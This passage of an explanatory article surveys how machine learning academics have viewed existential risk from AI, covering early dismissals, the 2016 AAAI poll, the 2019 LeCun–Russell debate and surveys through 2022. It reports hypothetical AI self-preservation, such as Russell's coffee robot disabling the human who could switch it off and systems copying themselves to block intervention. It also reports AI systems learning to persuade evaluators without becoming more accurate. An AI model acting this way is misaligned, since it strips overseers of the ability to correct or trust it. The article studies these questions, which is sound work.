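# How machine learning academics regard existential risk from AI

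## What does it mean for AI researchers to take extinction risk seriously?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data, underlies today's chatbots and software agents. Academics in this field have disagreed about existential risk since the mid-2010s, when most dismissed it. Some now consider it one of the most pressing problems they face. Others think it distracts from harms that AI already causes, or doubt that anyone can forecast it.

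### The worry in outline

The basic worry is that people will build AI systems more capable than humans, that these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody will then be able to correct them. Here, a system "pursues a goal" if its behaviour keeps steering towards some outcome, whether or not it is conscious. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry in the 1950s and 1960s, before modern machine learning.

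Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) give a detailed modern statement of the argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. They and their colleagues start from the premise that nothing fundamental stops AI progress at the human level. Companies are also working to make AI systems autonomous, which means able to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. Developers train such a system with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour that usually captures only part of what they want, and the training data never cover every situation the system will meet. The system may therefore come out of training with goals its developers did not choose. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it might copy itself across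 servers, acquire money or exploit security holes, and so keep people from intervening.

The paper also describes a quieter route to extinction, in which firms, governments and armies may hand important decisions to AI systems because rivals who do so work faster and more cheaply. According to the paper, the result could include "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

Small experiments illustrate the step about unintended goals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that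 their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Both failures are harmless in themselves, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider the evidence still insufficient to determine whether and how such tendencies would scale up to a loss of control.

The report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where they have the access to do damage. Much of the disagreement among experts is about whether these three conditions will ever coincide. Some expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report mainly examines systems that actively undermine control, while the definition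 in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases where people passively give control away.

### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and present harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His definition covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted by Ruby, Pace and colleagues on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research. Philosophers still argue about the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether to define the loss in terms of potential or of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under either definition, extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe.

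Catastrophic risk is a wider class that includes very large harms, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, even if they are not permanent. The Black Death may have killed about that share of the world's population in the fourteenth century, but it was not an existential catastrophe because populations recovered. An outcome can also be existential even if most people survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes this point about irreversible loss of control, which could leave humanity alive but completely marginalised.

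Present harms are those AI already causes, including discrimination by algorithms, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Investigators can document these cases and identify the people affected, which they cannot do for an extinction that has not happened. Official reviews have also begun to treat the two subjects separately. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and aimed to complement other assessments that cover the broader concerns.

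Researchers often summarise their view of the danger as a single number, p(doom), an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and spread widely in 2023. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from the American news outlet Axios, collects figures that range from Hinton's 10–20% to the 99.99% of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. These figures are hard to compare because they cover different time spans and because some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

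### Academics and their conferences

A mainstream machine learning academic is, roughly, a professor, postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student who works on machine learning at a university and publishes at the field's main conferences. This excludes philosophers such as Bostrom, staff of AI safety organisations, and researchers who work only for companies.

The main AI conferences are NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML, ICLR and AAAI. In many sciences a researcher's reputation depends on journal articles, but computing's primary publication venue is peer-reviewed conferences, as the Computing Research Association's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) advises institutions that assess computing researchers. A paper at one of these conferences therefore counts towards a doctorate, a job or a promotion. *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*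 (2025) describes "immense pressure" on doctoral students to publish there, which leads to anxiety and job insecurity. This pressure gives students good reason to choose topics that reviewers already respect.

The meetings are large. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, and it accepted 5,290 (24.52%) of the 2025 submissions, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions. When it opened in Seoul in July, 20,456 people were attending in person, compared with 2,429 in Sydney in 2017. The next NeurIPS begins on 6 December 2026, with sites in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

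At NeurIPS, reviewers score each paper and the authors respond. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and consults a senior area chair, and the program chairs examine disputed cases. The program chairs concede that the process is noisy, and note that existing reviewers may lack the expertise to judge new topics whose specialist communities are still forming. Rejection of a paper on existential risk is therefore weak evidence of hostility to the subject, especially since NeurIPS rejects about three in four papers.

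Besides its main track, NeurIPS has separate tracks for evaluations and datasets and for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result. It also hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals. It asked reviewers to consider scientific merit, broader impact and the quality of the organisers and speakers, and it also sought a balance among research areas. Each workshop usually issues its own call for papers, so a workshop paper has not passed the main track's review.

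### Universities and companies

Academic and industrial research overlap, particularly among prominent researchers. The acknowledgments of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* list company roles for several professors. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan of Berkeley took a post there after writing the paper, and her Berkeley colleagues Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell had each co-founded a company. The organising committee for this year's NeurIPS meeting also includes people with joint affiliations, such as Georgia Tech and Google (NeurIPS, 2026).

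Companies also build most of the systems that academics study. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

Publication records give a more mixed picture. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that joint work at leading conferences has grown notably compared with about 2010. However, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, although it remains above its 2014 level. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), an analysis of preprints, finds that academics and company authors publish together far less often than they would if co-authors were matched at random. These findings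 are compatible, because joint papers can become more common and still be rarer than chance would produce, and a few well-connected professors can hold company posts while most of their colleagues do not. In practice, this makes it difficult to learn what "academics" think from a sample of conference authors, which will include company employees and people who are both academics and company employees.

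### Belief, respectability and institutions

A worry's standing in a field consists of what researchers privately believe about it, what they can say about it publicly without harming their reputations, and what institutions publish and host.

Suppose a professor of computer vision puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% in an anonymous survey. She never mentions the risk in lectures or grant applications, because she expects her colleagues to think less of her. That year, the largest conference in her field accepts a workshop on the subject. Her survey answer would suggest that she is worried, her public record would suggest that she has no interest in the subject, and a count of workshops would suggest that her field has welcomed it.

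Private belief, public respectability and institutional treatment therefore each need their own evidence. Anonymous surveys are the best guide to private belief, among them the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. Open letters, interviews and researchers' memories of how colleagues reacted are evidence of public respectability. The preamble to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says the statement is short because such concerns are difficult to voice. Its organisers wanted signatures, which gave them some reason to attribute researchers' silence to reluctance rather than disbelief. Conference programmes are evidence of institutional treatment, though a programme committee can host a debate without taking a side.

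### Three broad positions

Researchers who prioritize existential risk argue mainly from what is at stake. A permanent loss leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, so preparation has to happen beforehand. They don't need to think extinction is likely, because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

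Researchers who give priority to present harms may accept that extinction is possible but object to where attention, money and legislation go. Biased algorithms already refuse people loans and jobs, and at least some of the remedies already exist. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reply that the choice is "not a question of either/or", because present and future risks often share mechanisms and solutions. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the 2023 statement, also called it crucial to address the harms that people already suffer. Whether the two causes compete is partly a factual matter. Better auditing of AI models could serve both, but an hour of a legislator's time usually goes to one or the other.

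Other researchers hold that the forecasts have no scientific basis. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and the systems in question do not yet exist. Axios states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Yann LeCun, a prominent machine learning researcher and long-standing sceptic, calls any such number a wild guess, though he also considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That second remark is itself a forecast, and a lack of good evidence counts against confident reassurance as well as confident alarm, so a sceptic who expects no catastrophe needs separate reasons for that view.

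Many people fit more than one description. Hinton signed the 2023 statement and offers his own p(doom), yet he agrees with LeCun that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". A researcher may also reject the forecasts and therefore prefer to work on present harms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is one attempt to find out what divides experts.

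### Periods from 2014 to 2026

The boundaries below are approximate, and the periods overlap in places.

- 2014–2015: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brings the worry to a wide public, and most machine learning academics dismiss it.
- 2016–2021: ESPAI begins, and the subject remains marginal at the main conferences.
- 2022–2023: Acceptance widens, and well-known academics issue public warnings.
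- 2023–2024: Critics answer that the worry is a distraction, or hype.
- 2024–2026: New surveys appear, including one by University College London of more than 4,000 AI researchers, and disputes over survey methods continue.

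## Why did most academics dismiss the worry in the 2010s?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that researchers had to learn how to control a machine far more intelligent than people before anyone built one. He likened humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" (quoted in BioEdge, a bioethics news site). The physicist Stephen Hawking later said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (quoted at a World Science Festival panel). The entrepreneur Elon Musk told guests at a dinner, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous", according to Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI laboratory (cited in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018).

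Bostrom, Hawking and Musk were not machine learning researchers. Many people who were answered them with scorn.

### The best-known dismissals

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told readers to "relax" and called worrying about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He thought malevolent AI was probably centuries away, and that with spectacular luck, thirty more years of work would produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. He argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could sort pictures of cats from other pictures but gave a machine no intentions and little idea of what a cat is. He wrote that the Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, and that it could not tell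 a person from any other obstacle.

The most famous dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 he told a reporter that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, shows that he was mainly making a point about research priorities, though people often repeat the line as a joke about absurd fears. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said, "I don't know how to productively work on that". He expected human-level AI to need very different algorithms, because translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did. He worried more about job losses. He later repeated the comparison more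 bluntly, saying "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, convenes a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. Its first panel, which had seventeen members, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

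The first of those statements denied only an *imminent* threat, and the panel was looking at life in a typical North American city up to 2030, leaving out military uses. The second has no time limit. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in IEEE Spectrum, rebutted it and called it surprising that AI researchers themselves would now claim such AI is impossible. Brooks and Oren Etzioni, another prominent sceptic, both sat on the AI100 panel, so its report was not independent of the other dismissals.

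Brooks returned to the subject in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), where he complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how soon. In the version that Boing Boing excerpted in *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make* (2017), his list of "things that are not going to happen" included an AI with alien values that might try to destroy humanity.

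LeCun was milder, at least at first. According to a commenter's summary of a talk, in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, but thought that until then people should discuss the risk without acting on it. The summary is second-hand, but it fits what he later wrote.

### Was the technology too far off to matter?

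Nearly all the sceptics forecast that human-level AI was many decades or centuries away and judged that work on its dangers could therefore wait.

Brooks cited an analysis of 95 predictions, made since 1950, about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts had given much the same answers, and he concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If he was right, his own estimate of centuries was also a guess. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of the leading AI textbook, offered a precedent from physics for distrusting such forecasts. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction.

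One anecdote cannot show that confident pessimists are usually wrong, but AI has advanced faster since 2016 than the sceptics expected. The third AI100 panel reported in November 2026 that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be by then. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel also found that AI was already transforming mathematics and software development, fields people had believed were beyond its reach, and that risks once seen as "pure science fiction" were emerging. A Stanford HAI talk on the findings discusses why people in the field underestimated how far they could get by training larger systems on more data.

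Brooks's forecasts can at least be checked. In January 2018 he published dated predictions running to 2050, and he reviews them every New Year's Day (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*). His views have not softened much. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him denying that the world is about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists with AI programs.

According to the notes in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Etzioni named several developments that would warn that human-level AI was approaching. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense. Language models largely solved Winograd schemas within a few years. These warning signs make the "too far off" argument testable, but they help only if they appear early enough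 to leave time for the safety work.

Whether safety work could wait depended on how long it would take, which the sceptics seldom discussed. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), two advocates of safety research wrote that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but wanted to start at once because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades of research and coordination. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars assumes that people could deal with the problem as it arose, because overpopulation builds up slowly and in plain view. His stronger point was that nobody knew how to do useful research on a machine that did not exist. That was a reasonable complaint in 2015, when the technical literature was small, but it was as much a reason to look for tractable problems as to stay away.

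### The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, followed by the question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

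| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He combined the last two answers and concluded that about 92% of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the article's headline, the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

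Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll had not asked whether AI threatened humanity. They added that its figures could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Russell, one of the most worried people in the field, had himself answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that the field was not worried. Bostrom also thought the dates in his own expert surveys were too early, and had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough.

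Ticking "more than 25 years" in the poll did not show whether a fellow thought safety research was urgent. A fellow who expected superintelligence in forty years, and believed that making it safe would take thirty years of research, would tick that box and still want the research to begin within the decade. A colleague who expected superintelligence in a thousand years would tick it too, and could sensibly ignore the subject. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to disregarding climate change because its worst effects lie more than 25 years ahead.

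For evidence about the danger itself, Dafoe and Russell cited the survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote that more than half of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". That figure has its own weakness, because it combines merely bad outcomes with existential catastrophe. The first ESPAI survey, also from 2016, separated the two and found a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

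Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, conceded little on the main point. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that his article had supplied some, but he apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The poll is still decent evidence that senior AI researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, and that a quarter of those who answered thought it would never arrive, but it provides almost no evidence about how many of the others were worried.

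### The 2019 exchange over "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In September 2019, critics publicly challenged two more arguments, which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had made in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The first was that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two went together in primates because social dominance helped clever animals reproduce, but orangutans are also intelligent, and they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. The second was that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, whereas AI systems never went through it and would have only the goals that people set for them.

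LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several leading researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any goal.

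Russell illustrated the idea with a minimal example of a robot in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Success earns a reward of 1, and the human intervenes with probability *p*. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button first, so pressing is the better policy whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that this result doesn't require hatred, lust for power or a built-in survival instinct.

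This is a sound reply to the claim that a machine must have a special drive before it becomes dangerous. But it does not show that real machines will behave this way. Zador questioned why pressing the button would be the best plan, since humans might retaliate or build robots whose only job is to protect people from other robots. In the example, pressing the button carries some penalty *c*, and the robot gains only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Russell answered that he had described a specific model and that the conclusion was true in that model. Both were right, and the open question was how large *c* would be in practice.

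LeCun argued that engineers would build safeguards into powerful machines. He wrote that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without them, and that a competent designer would also include a way to add new terms to the objective as unforeseen problems appeared. He compared the worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine specialised in neutralising it. His best argument was that societies already correct the behaviour of children, companies and governments through education and law, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly.

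Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, partly agreed with LeCun. She considered aligning machines with human values an unsolved research problem, but asked why anyone would build a coffee robot able to kill without also teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, replied that there are too many such caveats to list individually, and that commercial pressure leads people to sell systems before they are safe.

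Russell's best point drew on an example LeCun had given. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, once the bad effects were clear. He regarded this as ordinary maintenance, while Russell took it as proof that competent engineers do put wrong objectives into powerful systems. The episode supports both of them, since Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. But Facebook could correct it because the software could not resist, so the episode provides no evidence on the point at issue, which is whether correction would still work on a system capable of foreseeing and preventing it.

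LeCun also said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample. He argued that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, yet they had outmanoeuvred everyone else in pursuit of profit.

Yoshua Bengio, who both moderated and argued, thought the two sides might differ mostly in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the alignment problem, but Russell would not. Bengio was hopeful about a solution but could not rule out systems clever enough to defeat attempts to constrain them. He also thought LeCun's analogy with law applied less well to more powerful agents. When people were the only agents, a badly chosen rule did only local damage. A more powerful agent can exploit the gaps in a rule more easily and do more harm before anyone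 reacts. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had made a similar point to Scientific American, saying that humanity invented the fire extinguisher after many accidents with fire, but that with human-level AI "we want to get things right the first time".

Near the end LeCun argued that the danger was too distant to discuss usefully. Essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, he wrote, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task without further regard to the objective. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell countered that a wrong objective will do more damage when a system pursues it better, and that people can see this without knowing how the system will do so. LeCun's description of AI systems was fair in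 2019 but is now outdated, since companies build and sell agents that devise and carry out long plans.

Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence at the time, later judged the whole debate confused. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he said the participants should have asked how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a realistic environment and a range of objectives the agent might have, or how probable it is that training produces such behaviour. He has since added that it is a misconception to treat a reward as the system's goal, because reward shapes what a system learns but does not necessarily become its goal. This point equally weakens Russell's example as a forecast and LeCun's assurance that people can simply write the goals they want into the machine.

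Turner did not think the debate had significantly changed anyone's mind. LeCun still calls the fear of extinction "preposterous" in Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023).

### The fear of another AI winter

AI research has gone through two "AI winters", in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Researchers who remembered these winters had reason to dislike warnings about superintelligence, because such warnings made AI sound more powerful than it was.

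The AI100 panel made a related argument in 2016. It warned that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and so delay work on making it safe. This argument is about the effects of alarm and has no bearing on whether the danger is real. It also failed as a prediction about money. Warnings grew louder over the following decade, yet by 2026 the third AI100 panel was describing investment in AI infrastructure as unprecedented in scale and speed. The earlier AI winters had followed broken promises, and fear of AI played little part in them.

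Those winters may have mattered more for the habit of mind they left. In *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023), a researcher recalled assuming before 2012 that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher had come to think that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. They had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving.

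### The 2015 open letter and the Asilomar principles

Some academics took the worry seriously throughout this period. In 2008–2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, assembled a group of experts to discuss long-term possibilities as well as nearer concerns, which later led to AI100. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who worried about superintelligence, including Bostrom and Musk. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such work.

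Russell, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun all signed the letter. LeCun's signature shows how little the letter committed anyone to. The text mentions avoiding "pitfalls" but not extinction, and the attached research agenda ranges from employment and the law on self-driving cars to the long-term control of very capable systems. A researcher could support all of that and still regard a machine takeover as fantasy. But the letter gave researchers respectable terms for discussing the subject, and small workshops on AI safety began to appear at the main conferences soon afterwards.

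The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. AI researchers there signed 23 principles, a number that Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* also gives. This time, one principle explicitly stated that catastrophic or existential risks from AI must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Sceptics could still sign in good conscience, because the principle requires almost no effort if the expected impact is near zero. Even so, researchers had now signed a document that used the words "existential risks", only a few months after the AI100 panel had found no cause for concern.

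Sympathisers at the time also disputed that the field was as dismissive as its best-known voices. *AI Researchers on AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed prestigious professors and industry scientists who had spoken of extreme risk or of a coming leap in machine intelligence. The blogger included only people with strong publication records and several clear statements, so the list is good evidence that respected dissenters existed, but it doesn't indicate how common they were. In January 2020, the same blog's *Book Review* treated Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about controlling superintelligent machines, as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about.

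### Did raising the subject cost researchers their reputations?

People who worried about AI in the 2010s often say that the subject was professionally dangerous, but the first-hand evidence for this is thin. The *New Scientist* essay's account of the profession's culture mentions no lost job, rejected paper or refused grant. It describes a field in which people had stopped asking the question, which would explain a general silence even if nobody was punished for breaking it. The author was also looking back from 2023 and urging more experts to speak up.

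Public ridicule is easy to document. Brooks accused worried people of fear mongering, and Etzioni published a comparison of Bostrom with Trump that he later regretted. Some of the contempt was directed at the sceptics. Russell told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the coffee argument to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun complained in the 2019 thread that Russell had called him stupid. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) drew parallels between doubts about AI risk and other kinds of scientific scepticism, and proposed interventions to reduce such doubts among AI researchers.

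A doctoral student who read the remarks of Brooks or Etzioni could reasonably have decided to keep quiet, but this is an inference, and testimony from students would be better evidence. Russell and Bengio spoke openly and remained eminent, but they were already established professors with little to lose, so their careers do not settle whether students felt pressure to keep quiet.

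## What did researchers say in surveys up to 2023?

The remarks of Brooks, Ng and Russell show what a few eminent people were willing to say in public. Between 2016 and 2023, five surveys collected the views of a large number of researchers in private. Newer surveys are a better guide to current opinion, but these five remain the best record of what researchers believed in those years.

### ESPAI 2016

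The first ESPAI survey ran in May and June 2016, a few months before Etzioni and the AI100 panel published their reassurances. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. About four in five respondents worked in academia. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, the team offered payment, promised confidentiality and left the subject out of the invitation.

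Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, which ESPAI defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. (The median is the middle answer when all of them stand in order of size.)

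These answers were far less dismissive than public talk at the time. At least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to an outcome whose only example was human extinction. Anyone who thought extinction was as remote a concern as overpopulation on Mars would have answered close to zero.

Respondents also read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system would deliver exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Only 11% thought it pointed to no real problem, and 70% considered the problem at least moderately important. However, 63% thought that working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. Private opinion therefore differed from the public dismissals mainly on whether the danger was real, since most respondents agreed with the sceptics that the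 work could wait.

They also agreed with the sceptics about timing. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, which fits the AAAI fellows' most common answer of "more than 25 years". For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh asked specialists in AI and robotics a similar question about dates. Grace and colleagues note that his medians of 2061 and 2065 were close to their own 2057. The ESPAI respondents therefore expected a long wait but still gave disaster some probability, a combination that Etzioni's poll could not have detected.

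Seniority may explain part of the gap between public and private opinion. The famous sceptics were established figures, while the respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) than a sample of people who did not reply. But Grace and colleagues regard these differences as small, and in the 2023 survey seniority had little effect on answers to the same question.

### The 2019 survey

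*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of a similar population from September and October 2019. The survey went to 3,030 researchers, most of whom had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The rest had responded to the 2016 survey. In total, 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) presents the forecasts from the same survey. It gives the response rate as 20% of 2,652 researchers, apparently because it treats the people from 2016 as a separate sample.

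The question about long-run impact received 373 answers. The medians below do not add up to 100%, because the middle respondent differs from row to row.

| Long-run impact on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 2% |

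There is only weak evidence for the large fall in worry that the last row appears to show. Zhang and colleagues also turned each set of answers into a single score, on which a neutral outcome counts as 0 and an "on balance good" one as 1. The average rose from 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most respondents in 2019 were also considering a weaker technology, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own surveys because of such changes in wording.

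In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from just under half in 2016. The definition of safety research had also changed, and Zhang and colleagues caution that this may account for some of the rise. They described it as work that makes AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which is broad enough that a researcher who cared only about self-driving cars could have wanted it given a higher priority.

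Concern about AI was common among researchers in 2019, but much of it was about near-term harms. Asked which issues companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years, the survey's respondents rated five especially highly: bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They gave less importance than the American public did to "value alignment", meaning that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and in line with human values.

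### The 36% who found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible

The figure that newspapers quoted most often came from a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues collected opinions on about thirty controversies in the field in May and June 2022. They advertised the survey openly on Twitter, on mailing lists and with flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. Although 480 people completed it, the results cover only the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. That is about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met that condition, and Americans are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

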